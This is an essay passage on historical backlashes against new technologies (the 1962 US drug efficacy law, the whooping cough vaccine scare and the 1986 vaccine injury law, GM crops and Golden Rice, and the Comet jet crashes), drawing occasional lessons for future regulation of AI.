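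However, sales are a poor guide to whether a drug works. Many illnesses improve without treatment, and patients often feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient. A doctor could prescribe a useless drug for decades and see most patients recover. This is a serious problem for Peltzman's calculation, which assumes that four years of experience reveal a drug's true value.

Peltzman checked his results against expert opinion. The American Medical Association had evaluated 80 of the new chemical entities from 1960 to 1962. By his deliberately harsh count, 8 of them were possibly ineffective, and another 8 were no better than something cheaper. Of 94 later drugs, 2 were possibly ineffective and 7 were no better than something cheaper, so the proportion of doubtful drugs fell from 20% to about 10%, though the difference could be due to chance. Hospitals, whose expert committees might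 have been harder to fool, bought few of the older drugs at first but doubled those drugs' market share within four years.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the answer. Peltzman's figures imply that buyers spent about $185 million in the first year on a typical year's new chemical entities before the law. Suppose that a fraction *f* of that money went on drugs that did nothing, that doctors never found out, and that every drug approved after 1962 worked. The law would then break even when

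(1 − *f*) × 51.9 − *f* × 185 = 9.9,

which gives an *f* of about 18%. If fewer than 18% of sales were worthless, the law cost buyers more than it saved them. If more were, it saved them money. The medical association's evaluations suggest a figure below that, since at most 10% of the older drugs it assessed were ineffective.

The FDA's efficacy review was much less favourable to the old drugs. Congress had told the agency to check whether the medicines it had approved since 1938, on evidence of safety alone, were also effective, and panels from the National Academy of Sciences did the first assessment. The FDA eventually judged about three in ten of more than 3,000 products ineffective. Many of these were combinations of existing drugs, which Peltzman had already assumed were worth nothing to buyers beyond their price, so the review does not simply refute his estimate. But it shows that ineffective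 products could stay on sale for years without doctors abandoning them.

Approval may also be valuable in itself if it gives people a reason to trust new drugs. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, emphasises the agency's reputation and argues that regulation can help a market exist by giving buyers confidence. Peltzman recognised in a footnote that buyers might want independent testing that no private company could profitably sell, in which case the amendments could have increased demand for new drugs and encouraged companies to develop more of them. He found lower demand after 1962 instead, but his data end in 1970, and trust may take longer than that to build.

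### How the lag closed

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies fees for reviewing their drugs. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers and in return accepted deadlines for its decisions. Unlike in Kelsey's time, a drug was not automatically approved if the agency missed its deadline. Typical approval time fell from around two years to around one by the end of the 1990s, and since then new drugs have usually reached the United States before Europe. The FDA now aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application, or six months for drugs that could offer a major improvement. European approval commonly takes more than a year.

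Congress kept the requirement to prove efficacy, so much of the delay at the review stage must have come from having too few reviewers and no deadlines. Lawmakers could have fixed both in 1962 but took 30 years to do so. The fees did not shorten the clinical trials that come before an application, which remain slow and expensive.

Faster reviews may also carry a risk. Carpenter and his colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their analysis. If an AI accident led Congress to require official testing of medical AI, how long patients waited could depend as much on the number of qualified testers as on how strict the tests were.

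## Vaccine lawsuits and the US compensation law of 1986

A backlash can begin without an accident. In the 1970s and 1980s, many parents came to believe that the whooping cough (pertussis) vaccine was causing brain damage in children. Later studies found no good evidence for this, but by then children in several countries had died of whooping cough, and lawsuits had left the United States with only one manufacturer of the vaccine. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that shielded manufacturers from the backlash, whereas the drug law of 1962 had restricted them.

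### How the scare spread

The vaccine contained whole killed pertussis bacteria, so doctors call it the whole-cell vaccine. They usually gave it in a combination with diphtheria and tetanus vaccines, known as DTP. It often caused pain and fever, and occasionally the fever was high enough to cause convulsions.

*The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare* (Prabhu, 2025) traces the alarm to a small London study. In January 1974, doctors at Great Ormond Street hospital described about three dozen children, seen over 11 years, who had developed serious neurological illness soon after a dose. Around 80% of British children were getting the vaccine, in several doses during infancy, so a few were bound to fall ill just afterwards by coincidence. The doctors acknowledged this but still thought the vaccine was probably responsible.

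Newspapers and television covered the story, and parents formed a group to demand compensation. The government's expert committee continued to recommend the vaccine, but ministers did little to promote it. In a 1977 survey, 47 of 97 general practitioners said they would not recommend the vaccine unless a parent asked for it. Parents could picture an injured child on television much more easily than the disease, which few of them had ever seen. It killed about 1,000 people a year in England and Wales in the 1940s but only 13 in 1974. *The pertussis vaccine controversy in Great Britain, 1974-1986* connects the scare with a distrust of vaccines that goes back to the compulsory vaccination laws of the 19th century, so the study may have mostly revived an old suspicion.

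The first large investigation did not settle the matter. Between 1976 and 1979 British researchers studied about 1,000 children admitted to hospital with diseases of the central nervous system, and compared them with similar children who were well. Only 35 of the sick children had received the pertussis vaccine in the week before they fell ill. The researchers estimated one case of lasting damage per 310,000 doses. If 80% of the roughly 700,000 babies born in Britain each year received three doses, that would have meant

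700,000 × 0.8 × 3 ÷ 310,000 ≈ 5 children a year.

Even this estimate of the risk was probably too high. A reanalysis of the same data and several large controlled studies found no evidence that the vaccine caused permanent neurological illness, and in 1990 the paediatrician James Cherry called the supposed condition a myth. In 2006 Australian neurologists tested 14 people with brain disorders that doctors had blamed on vaccination, and found that 11 had mutations in *SCN1A*, a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. Fever from the vaccine may have set off the first seizure in a child with such a mutation, but the epilepsy would almost certainly have appeared anyway.

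### What happened where vaccination fell

Gangarosa, Galazka and colleagues (1998), in *Impact of Anti-Vaccine Movements on Pertussis Control*, compared four countries that kept vaccinating with eight where opposition had disrupted vaccination. The Swedish and Japanese figures below come from their paper, and the British figures come from Prabhu.

| Country | Vaccination rate before the scare | Lowest rate | What followed |
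|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 90% in 1974 | 12% in 1979 | More than 10,000 reported cases a year |
| Japan (infants) | Nearly 80% in 1974 | 10% in 1976 | More than 13,000 cases and 41 deaths in 1979 |
| Britain | About 80% | About 30% in 1978 | More than 102,500 cases and about 36 deaths in 1977–79 |

Gangarosa's team concluded that whooping cough was 10 to 100 times less common in countries that kept vaccinating than in those where vaccination was disrupted. The exact ratio may be unreliable, because countries counted cases differently and not every country in the disrupted group had a scare like Britain's. In one West German survey, only about 11% of children born in 1976 had received the vaccine, and the share was about the same for those born in 1983, because many doctors there regarded whooping cough as a normal childhood illness. The changes over time within Britain and Japan are more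 convincing, since epidemics came after vaccination fell and cases declined once it recovered.

In 1981, Japan began replacing the whole-cell vaccine with an acellular one, which contains a few purified parts of the bacterium and causes fewer fevers. Sweden stopped using the whole-cell vaccine in 1979 and did not resume general vaccination until 1996, when it also had an acellular version. Swedish children went 17 years without routine protection, although a vaccine was available throughout.

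The British Cabinet accepted the principle of compensation in 1977, partly to restore confidence, and in 1979 the government paid £10,000 each to 349 children. But vaccination recovered slowly, reaching 92% only by 1992. The promise of compensation after an injury gives parents who fear brain damage little reason to accept the risk. Two epidemics, a large advertising campaign and payments to doctors who met vaccination targets probably did more to persuade them.

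### Lawsuits and shortages in the United States

American parents mostly kept vaccinating their children, partly because schools required it. A 1982 television programme, *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, spread fear of the DTP vaccine, but that fear led to lawsuits more than refusals. Families filed nine suits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. The third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual DTP sales.

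Lederle then had production problems in 1984, and the country ran short of DTP vaccine. Lawsuits had driven out the other companies that could have filled the gap, though they did not cause the production problems. The lawsuits also raised the price of DTP, which had cost well under a dollar a dose at the start of the decade. By 1986 Lederle was charging about $11 and setting aside roughly $8 of that for legal claims.

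A company selling a cheap vaccine to millions of healthy infants earns very little from each child, while a single verdict for a disabled child can cost it millions of dollars. If juries sometimes blame the vaccine by mistake, a company may reasonably leave the market even when it is sure its vaccine is safe.

### How the 1986 law works

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act moved most of these claims out of the ordinary courts. Congress had limited the liability of nuclear reactor owners in 1957 for a similar reason. Under the vaccine law, an injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer, and doesn't have to prove fault. Government medical staff review the records, and a special master, an official who acts much like a judge, decides the claim.

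The special master first consults the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists the covered vaccines, the injuries associated with each, and how soon after vaccination each injury should appear. For a severe allergic reaction, for example, the limit is four hours. If the injury and timing match, the special master presumes the vaccine was the cause unless the government proves otherwise. For any other injury, the petitioner must show a plausible medical theory, a logical chain of cause and effect, and suitable timing. This is still easier than a lawsuit, in which the petitioner would also have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

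Successful petitioners receive money for medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, and the family of someone who dies receives $250,000. The programme usually pays lawyers whether they win or lose, and forbids them to take a share of the award. The money comes from a tax on vaccines. American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* gives the rate as $0.75 for each disease a dose prevents, so a vaccine against three diseases carries a tax of $2.25. The original tax on DTP was $4.56, much less than Lederle's $8, and a manufacturer could plan for it.

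Nobody can sue a manufacturer for more than $1,000 without going through the programme first. A petitioner who dislikes the result can reject it and go to court, but the law has made such claims much weaker. A manufacturer that followed federal rules generally can't be held liable for punitive damages or for failing to warn patients directly. The law also rules out liability for "unavoidable" side effects of a vaccine that the company made properly and sold with proper warnings.

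The Supreme Court ruled on the meaning of "unavoidable" in 2011, in a case about Hannah Bruesewitz, who began having seizures within a day of a DTP dose in 1992. After their petition failed, her parents sued, arguing that Lederle should have used a safer design. The Court rejected the claim by six votes to two. Justice Scalia reasoned that a company could always avoid a side effect by selling a different vaccine, so "unavoidable" would mean nothing if families could challenge the design. Justice Sotomayor thought a side effect was unavoidable only if no feasible alternative would have prevented it without raising the vaccine's cost or reducing its usefulness. Under the majority's interpretation, courts can hear claims about contaminated batches and bad warnings, but not claims that the company should have developed a better vaccine.

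### Did the law preserve the supply?

The pressure on manufacturers eased after 1986. Prabhu judges that the law achieved its immediate aims, and both the timing and the economics support this view. But the law could not guarantee supply. Between 2000 and 2002, the United States ran short of vaccines against eight of eleven childhood diseases, largely because of production problems and companies leaving the market for reasons other than lawsuits. The law also deserves little credit for parents continuing to vaccinate their children, since American vaccination rates had not collapsed before it passed.

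Critics say that the law left manufacturers with too little reason to make vaccines safer. Malone News' *Kennedy Can End Big Pharma's COVID Immunity With a Signature*, an article by a vaccine critic, recalls that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. made this argument in 2024, when he endorsed a bill to end the protection. He became health secretary the following year. The worry is reasonable in principle, because a company that does not pay for injuries may spend less on preventing them. But before 1986, when manufacturers faced the full cost of lawsuits, two of the three left the market instead of redesigning the vaccine. American infants received the gentler acellular vaccine in the 1990s, well after the law took effect but about 15 years later than in Japan. Critics could reasonably hold that delay against the manufacturers.

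The acellular vaccine also shows why a jury would struggle to judge a vaccine's design. It causes fewer fevers than the older vaccine but protects less well, and whooping cough has increased again in countries that use it. A jury hearing the case of a child who had a seizure after the older vaccine would not see the babies who might catch whooping cough because of the newer one.

Another complaint is that the programme treats injured people badly. Congress wanted decisions within 240 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) cites a 2014 government audit, which found that petitions filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average, or three and a half excluding the many autism claims. The average is now two to three years, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, which helps run the programme. Much of the delay is due to a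 shortage of special masters, the officials who decide claims. The law allows only eight, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) reports more than 3,400 pending petitions in September 2025, or over 400 each. The payment for a death has stayed at $250,000 since 1986, when it was worth about three times as much.

Cherry had the opposite complaint. He thought the programme gave official approval to unscientific ideas about what vaccines do. By August 2026 it had compensated 1,274 petitions about DTP and dismissed 2,711. Many of the successful ones must have involved brain disorders that the vaccine probably did not cause. Across all vaccines the programme has paid about $5.6 billion, and about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government does not accept that the vaccine was to blame. Since 2006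 it has compensated 11,050 petitions while manufacturers distributed about 5.65 billion doses, or

11,050 ÷ 5,652 million doses ≈ 2 per million.

Paying doubtful claims may be worthwhile if it keeps a useful product on sale. But people can point to the payments as proof that vaccines are dangerous, so compensation meant to reduce lawsuits may help to prolong fear of vaccines.

A similar scheme for AI would be harder to design. Officials know which vaccines they cover and roughly which injuries to expect, but nobody could yet list the same for AI agents, which might harm people who had never used them. There is also less reason to give up the deterrent effect of lawsuits, because AI companies have not left the market for fear of them. The vaccine law would be a better model for a particular medical use of AI, such as reading scans, if lawsuits began driving useful products off the market.

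### Polio, rotavirus and Lyme disease

Three other American vaccines ran into trouble, and the delays ranged from weeks to decades.

| Vaccine | Did it cause the harm? | Length of the interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Polio, 1955 | Yes: about 200 people paralysed and 10 dead | Weeks |
| Rotavirus, 1999 | Yes: a bowel obstruction in about 1 in 10,000 infants | More than 6 years |
| Lyme disease, 2002 | No good evidence that it did | More than 20 years |

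The polio case is the clearest example of haste. The government licensed Jonas Salk's vaccine on 12 April 1955, within hours of hearing that a large trial had succeeded. Cutter Laboratories in California had failed to kill all the virus in some batches, and within two weeks vaccinated children were becoming paralysed. Officials withdrew Cutter's vaccine, suspended the whole programme in early May, then released other companies' vaccine over the following weeks as it passed new checks. Parents did not give up on the vaccine, because they had seen too much polio and could blame one company for the accident. Reported polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957. The legal effects lasted longer. In 1958 a California jury decided that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to pay, and this precedent made it easier to sue other vaccine manufacturers.

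Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea. The first vaccine against it, RotaShield, went on sale in 1998, and a national reporting system soon received reports of infants whose bowel had partly folded into itself. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. The next American rotavirus vaccine arrived in February 2006, after its manufacturer ran a trial with about 70,000 infants, the size needed to rule out a similar risk. The delay therefore produced useful safety information, which the company collected even though it had liability protection.

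In the United States, where rotavirus killed perhaps 20 to 60 children a year, withdrawing RotaShield was defensible. Worldwide, the virus killed around half a million a year. Many poor countries would have gained from the vaccine even with its side effect, but their governments could hardly recommend one that Americans had rejected as unsafe. Most of these countries would have taken years to introduce it anyway, so the withdrawal was responsible for only some of those deaths.

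The Lyme vaccine, LYMErix, prevented about three-quarters of cases after three doses. Some patients blamed it for arthritis, which seemed plausible because of a theory that the vaccine could provoke the immune system to attack the joints. Regulators found no clear evidence of harm and left it on the market, but lawsuits and bad publicity continued, sales collapsed, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2002. No replacement went on sale during the next two decades, and Pfizer and Valneva did not begin the final-stage trial of one until 2022. LYMErix was not a routine childhood vaccine, so the 1986 law did not protect its manufacturer. Protection might have helped with the lawsuits, but not with the weak demand. Antibiotics cure most cases of Lyme disease, so few people felt they needed the vaccine.

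The case with the most harm had the shortest interruption. The length of the interruption seems to have depended less on the harm than on what people would lose without the vaccine and whether another company could supply it. Cutter's competitors already had a working polio vaccine, whereas the next rotavirus manufacturer had to finish developing and testing one.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The law's protection has become less certain under Kennedy. In July 2025 he called the compensation programme "broken" and promised to fix it. *RFK Jr. Revamps Commission That Advises on Vaccine Injury Program*, an article in The Defender, the news outlet of a group he founded, reports that he later removed at least four of the nine members of the programme's advisory commission. He has also suggested adding symptoms associated with autism to the injury table, and in 2026 a group of lawyers threatened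 to sue unless he added other injuries. Adding injuries would make it easier for petitioners to get compensation, but it would also give the eight special masters many more claims to handle.

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2025*, would change the rules on special masters. A 2023 version would have increased their number and more than doubled the payment for a death. COVID-19 vaccines remain in a separate, less generous programme, which had received almost 11,000 claims by March 2026.

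Some lawyers are already finding ways around the programme. If a special master misses the 240-day deadline, the petitioner may withdraw and sue. One lawyer had withdrawn about 320 petitions so that his clients could sue manufacturers. Many of the petitions concerned Gardasil, Merck's vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that people can sue only if they first filed their petitions on time.

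Other changes concern how doctors look for injuries. The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* describes a government clinic that opened in October 2026 to treat and study people who report health problems after vaccination. From January 2027 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, will pay doctors extra for the time they spend on suspected vaccine reactions. This could reveal rare side effects sooner, as the reporting system did with RotaShield. But the law professor Dorit Reiss, quoted in UA.News' *US prepares payments to doctors for help with vaccine side effects*, suggests that some of Kennedy's actions could make lawsuits easier.

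The biggest threat to the 1986 arrangement comes from changes to the vaccination schedule. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped universally recommending six childhood vaccines, including the flu vaccine. A federal court suspended the new schedule in March, and the government's appeal was still undecided on 10 November, according to The Vaccine Court's *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?* (2026). If the schedule took effect, Kennedy might try to remove the flu vaccine from the injury table, though it is unclear whether he has the power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026). If he succeeded, people who blamed the vaccine for an injury would lose access to the programme and could sue the manufacturer directly. The manufacturer might still owe the tax that pays for the programme, because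 only Congress can repeal that tax.

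## Genetically modified crops in Europe and the delay of Golden Rice

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, usually by inserting genes from another species. European governments stopped approving new GM crops in 1998, although nobody had shown that GM food had made anyone ill. Opposition to GM crops also affected Golden Rice, a GM rice meant to prevent blindness and death among poor children in Asia. Its supporters blame that opposition for the loss of more than a million years of healthy life. Critics reply that for most of the delay, the rice was not ready for farmers to grow.

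### How European opposition formed

BSE, or mad cow disease, did more than any other accident to turn Europeans against GM food, though it had nothing to do with genetic engineering. British cattle began falling ill with it in the 1980s, and ministers repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of cameras. In March 1996 the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. By the time officials began to reassure shoppers about GM food, many people no longer believed them.

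The first large shipments of GM soybeans reached Europe from the United States that autumn. Monsanto had altered the beans to survive its weedkiller, and American exporters mixed them with ordinary ones. Since soya goes into bread, chocolate and ready meals, shoppers could hardly avoid it. They therefore faced an unfamiliar risk they had not chosen. The new gene made weeding easier for farmers but gave shoppers no benefit they would notice.

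In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said on television that rats fed GM potatoes had grown poorly and had weakened immune systems. The potatoes were experimental and not on sale. His institute suspended him within days and did not renew his contract. In 1999 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, judged the experiment badly flawed, partly because it used too few rats and their diets differed in other ways. *The Lancet* still published some of the work, and many people thought the institute had punished Pusztai for speaking out.

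Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against GM crops, activists pulled up field trials, and newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein foods". Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998. Most large British supermarkets followed within about a year, and GM food had largely disappeared from British shelves before any law required it. The supermarkets lost little by switching, because they could easily buy ordinary soya and maize.

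### The moratorium and the rules that followed

From October 1998, European Union (EU) governments granted no new approvals for GM products, although the EU never passed a law to stop approvals. In June 1999, five governments announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The EU adopted such rules between 2001 and 2003. They require a scientific risk assessment for each product, and a label on any food with an ingredient that is more than 0.9% GM. The moratorium ended in May 2004, when the European Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn.

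The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" and that six countries had banned particular GM crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU's approval rules were too strict.

The ruling changed little on European farms. The only GM crop they grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain, and since 2015 any member country has been able to ban a crop that the EU has approved. Europeans had plenty of other food, and their farmers went on feeding imported GM soya to their animals, but people in poorer countries may have lost more. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused American maize that might be genetically modified, partly because its government feared losing agricultural exports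 to Europe.

### What Golden Rice was meant to do

A lack of vitamin A can blind children and make infections such as measles more dangerous. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that more than 125 million children under five were deficient. Between 250,000 and 500,000 went blind each year, and over half of those died within a year of losing their sight.

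Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain that people eat. The European scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer inserted genes that restarted the process in the grain, and published their prototype in 2000. It contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram of rice. Greenpeace objected that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kilograms of rice a day to get enough vitamin A from it.

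In 2005 the seed company Syngenta donated a new version with a gene from maize, which could produce up to 35 micrograms per gram. If Greenpeace's figure was based on the prototype, the amount a child would need fell to

3,000 grams × 1.6 ÷ 35 ≈ 137 grams a day,

which is within the range many Asian children eat. Most children also get some vitamin A from other food, so they would need less than this.

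| Date | Progress of Golden Rice |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Scientists publish the prototype |
| 2001 | Seeds reach the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines |
| 2005 | Syngenta donates the improved version |
| 2008 | IRRI is testing nine versions in four rice varieties |
| 2011–13 | IRRI and its Philippine partner run field trials of the most promising version |
| 2013 | Protesters destroy a test plot |
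| 2019 | Philippine regulators approve the rice as safe to eat |
| 2021 | They allow farmers to grow it |
| 2024 | A Philippine court revokes the permit |

### The estimate of what India lost

The economists Wesseler and Zilberman estimated the harm from the delay in India, assuming that Golden Rice could have gone on sale there in 2002. They measured it in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. India was losing about 2.3 million DALYs a year to vitamin A deficiency, including those from the deaths of some 71,600 young children.

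They relied on an earlier study's pessimistic forecast, in which the rice would save about 204,000 DALYs a year, or only 9% of the total. A ten-year delay would therefore cost about 2.04 million DALYs. The economists also counted a year of health in the future as worth 3% less for each year people have to wait for it. Discounted in this way, the benefits of a launch in 2002 came to 5.567 million DALYs, and starting ten years later reduced them by

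5.567 million × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.03¹⁰) ≈ 1.42 million.

The paper's summary describes this as 1.4 million life years lost over the decade, which is slightly misleading. About a quarter of the benefit comes from preventing illnesses that children recover from. Some of the loss also falls after 2012, because farmers would have adopted the rice gradually and a late start delays every stage of adoption.

The economists then asked how much harm India's government would have to fear from the rice for waiting to make sense. They valued each DALY at $500, which made an immediate launch worth $2.76 billion after costs. They supposed that a government which waited would have a 10% chance each year of learning whether its fears were justified, and that there was an even chance they were not. With a discount rate of just under 3%, waiting was worth

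0.5 × $2.76 billion × 0.1 ÷ (0.02955 + 0.1) ≈ $1.07 billion.

Waiting was therefore the better choice only if the government feared at least $1.7 billion of harm, the difference between the two values. That sum was about 85 times the cost of introducing the rice, and Wesseler and Zilberman treat it as a measure of the opposition's power. But they inferred the fear from the delay instead of measuring it. If India had no suitable rice to approve, the delay is not evidence of what its government feared.

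The model is more useful for understanding the timing of protests. If the government expects a doubt to be resolved within a year, it loses little by waiting, and a dollar of feared harm counts for about $1.94 in its decision. If the answer is ten years away, that dollar counts for $1.63. Opponents of any technology therefore have the most to gain from raising a new doubt just before regulators decide, whether or not there has been an accident.

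The DALY estimate depends heavily on the starting date. In 2002 the improved version did not exist, and IRRI had only just begun crossing the prototype into Asian varieties. The loss up to 2012 would be about 816,000 DALYs before discounting if a good Indian variety could have been ready by 2008, but zero if none could have been ready before 2012. Estimates of the lives lost by slowing AI likewise depend heavily on when its benefits could have arrived without the slowdown.

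### Was the rice ready?

In *Disembedding grain*, Stone and Glover (2016) argue that the main obstacle to Golden Rice was breeding. The first seeds to reach IRRI were of a type grown in the United States, so breeders had to cross the new genes into the varieties that Filipino farmers plant. After 14 years of work, the best Golden Rice still had a "yield drag": it produced less grain than the same variety without the added genes. Farmers who sell rice have little reason to plant a less productive kind. Stone concluded that opponents of GM crops "have not been the problem" (quoted in Washington University in St. Louis, 2016).

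The yield may have been low because the genes entered the plant's DNA at random places. In some versions they had landed inside other genes, in one case a gene associated with root development. Breeders later switched to a version called GR2E. In field tests in the Philippines and Bangladesh, it yielded as much as the varieties they had crossed it with.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that regulation had slowed the breeding. They explained that regulators approve each insertion of new genes separately. Inserting the genes directly into many local varieties and seeing which grew best would have been quicker, but each result would have needed its own expensive safety assessment. Developers therefore chose one insertion and spent years crossing it into other varieties. Wesseler and Zilberman defended the 2002 date by pointing out that experienced breeders had expected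 it.

This explains well why the developers worked so slowly, but it does not show that farmers could have had useful rice by 2002 under different rules, because scientists had not yet made the improved version. IRRI was testing nine insertions by 2008, so the rules did not stop it from comparing several. They did make a poor choice harder to correct, because switching to GR2E meant repeating much of the work. Regulation seems to have caused some of the delay after 2005 and very little of it before then.

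The opponents' direct effect on the research is harder to judge. Genetic Literacy Project, a website that promotes GM crops, argues that Stone and Glover never showed that activists were blameless. The plot that protesters destroyed in 2013 was only one of several. Opponents may have had a larger effect through the rules, which are partly a response to public fear. In India, opponents helped stop the government from considering the rice at all.

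Stone and Glover also doubt that the rice would have saved as many children as its supporters claim. The body needs fat to absorb beta-carotene, and the poorest children eat little fat. Wesseler and Zilberman cited a trial in China as evidence that the rice works, but the children in that trial ate balanced meals with plenty of fat. The journal retracted the paper reporting the trial in 2015 because the researchers had breached ethical rules. In the Philippines, vitamin supplements, fortified food and other programmes had already helped to cut vitamin A deficiency among children from 40.1% in 2003 to 15.2% in 2008. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that deficiency remained common in South Asia, which is why they studied India.

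Even successful Golden Rice might not reach the families who need it. In *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2020), Stone points out that many families with vitamin A-deficient children have no land to grow rice on. They would have to buy it or get it from the government, as they already do with vitamin supplements.

### The Philippine approval and the court ruling

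By 2018 regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had accepted Golden Rice as safe to eat, and the Philippines followed in 2019. Greenpeace (2020) objected that the developers had used only computer searches to check whether the inserted DNA might produce unintended proteins, and that each field trial had three repetitions instead of the recommended four. It is reasonable to ask for better data on both points, but neither objection is evidence that the rice harms anyone.

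In July 2021 the Philippine government issued a permit to grow the rice commercially. The Danforth Center's *Golden Rice Approved for Commercial Propagation in the Philippines* (2021) calls it the first such permit for a GM rice in South or Southeast Asia. The government registered a variety under the name Malusog in 2022, and farmers began small-scale planting.

Greenpeace, the farmers' group Masipag and others then went to court. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals granted them a Writ of Kalikasan, an order that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The court revoked the permit and also halted work on a GM eggplant. Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* (2024) reports that the order applies until the developers resolve all safety, health and legal issues. This condition is very hard to meet because scientists can always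 suggest another test.

PhilRice, the government institute that developed the variety with IRRI, appealed to the Supreme Court. Manila Bulletin (2025) reported in December that the court was still reviewing the case and that the US Department of Agriculture feared the Philippines could lose critical progress on both crops.

This is the clearest case of opponents causing a delay, because the rice had its permits and breeders had solved the yield problem. By December 2025 the delay had lasted about 20 months, far less than the decade that Wesseler and Zilberman attributed to the opposition in India. It could become much longer, because breeders keep improving ordinary rice, and farmers may not want Malusog in ten years if nobody has been allowed to update it.

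### Europe's new rules for gene-edited plants

Newer techniques can change a plant's existing DNA at a chosen place without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way fall under the rules for GM crops. The EU was stricter about these precise changes than about the random mutations that breeders have long caused with radiation or chemicals, because plants bred that way are exempt from the GM rules, as Madriz Sørensen (2026) points out in *EU Trilogue Opens Regulatory Pathway For Plants Developed Using New Genomic Techniques*.

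Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to relax the rules in December 2025. Parliament adopted the new law on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). The law divides gene-edited plants into two categories:

| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | A limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | More extensive or complex changes |
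| Approval | Officials check that the plant qualifies, then treat it like a conventional one | Risk assessment and authorisation, as for GM crops |
| Labels | On seeds only | On seeds and food |
| National bans on growing it | No | Yes |

Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot qualify as NGT-1, and organic farmers may not use plants from either NGT category. *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that most of the law will apply only from July 2028, almost 30 years after the moratorium began. The law does not help Golden Rice, which contains genes from other species. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no comparable route to market.

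The EU wrote its GM rules in response to crops like Monsanto's soybeans, then applied them to a technique that scientists developed years later. If lawmakers wrote rules for all AI systems after a scare about one kind, those rules could likewise restrict medical tools that nobody had yet invented.

### Could the industry have avoided the backlash?

GM companies could not have prevented mad cow disease, and extra safety tests on their soybeans would not have restored trust in the British government. This is a problem for the backlash argument. If people can turn against a technology without an accident, as they also did with the whooping cough vaccine, careful development removes only part of the risk of backlash.

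The companies did have some control over how they introduced their products. In early 1996, before the soybeans arrived, two British supermarkets began selling tomato paste made from GM tomatoes. The cans were clearly labelled and better value than ordinary paste, and they sold well. But sales fell after the Pusztai affair, and the shops withdrew the paste in 1999. Clear labels and a lower price did not protect the product once people had become suspicious of GM food in general.

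Golden Rice may have suffered because the industry used it to advertise GM crops. Stone and Glover describe how the industry turned to public relations after failing in Europe, and promoted the rice widely from 2000 although it was years from being ready. Opponents saw it as a way to make other GM crops acceptable, so they had reason to fight it even though it was meant for poor children. AI companies that use future cures to argue against regulation of the whole industry could create the same problem for medical AI.

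## The Comet crashes: was jet travel delayed, or only its pioneer?

Three British Comets, the first jet airliners, broke apart in the air within a year, killing all 99 people aboard. Air travellers still took to jets, whereas European shoppers turned against GM food without any accident. But the crashes ruined the Comet's lead, and American companies sold most of the jets that followed. A technology can therefore recover from an accident even when the firm or country that first brought it to market does not.

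### Three break-ups in eleven months

The de Havilland company began designing the Comet in 1946. The state airline BOAC flew the Comet's first paying passengers on 2 May 1952, at about twice the speed and height of other airliners. Exactly a year later, a Comet broke up in a violent thunderstorm near Calcutta. Indian investigators blamed either the storm or the pilot's attempts to control the aircraft in it.

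On 10 January 1954 a second Comet fell into the sea near the Italian island of Elba, in good weather. BOAC stopped its Comet services, and a committee of engineers considered every possible cause. It thought fire was the most likely and ordered a long list of modifications. The Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, admitted that nobody had found the cause, but recommended that flights resume because "everything humanly possible" had been done. Flights resumed on 23 March, while the Royal Navy was still bringing up wreckage. Sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, and the government withdrew the Comet's permission to fly.

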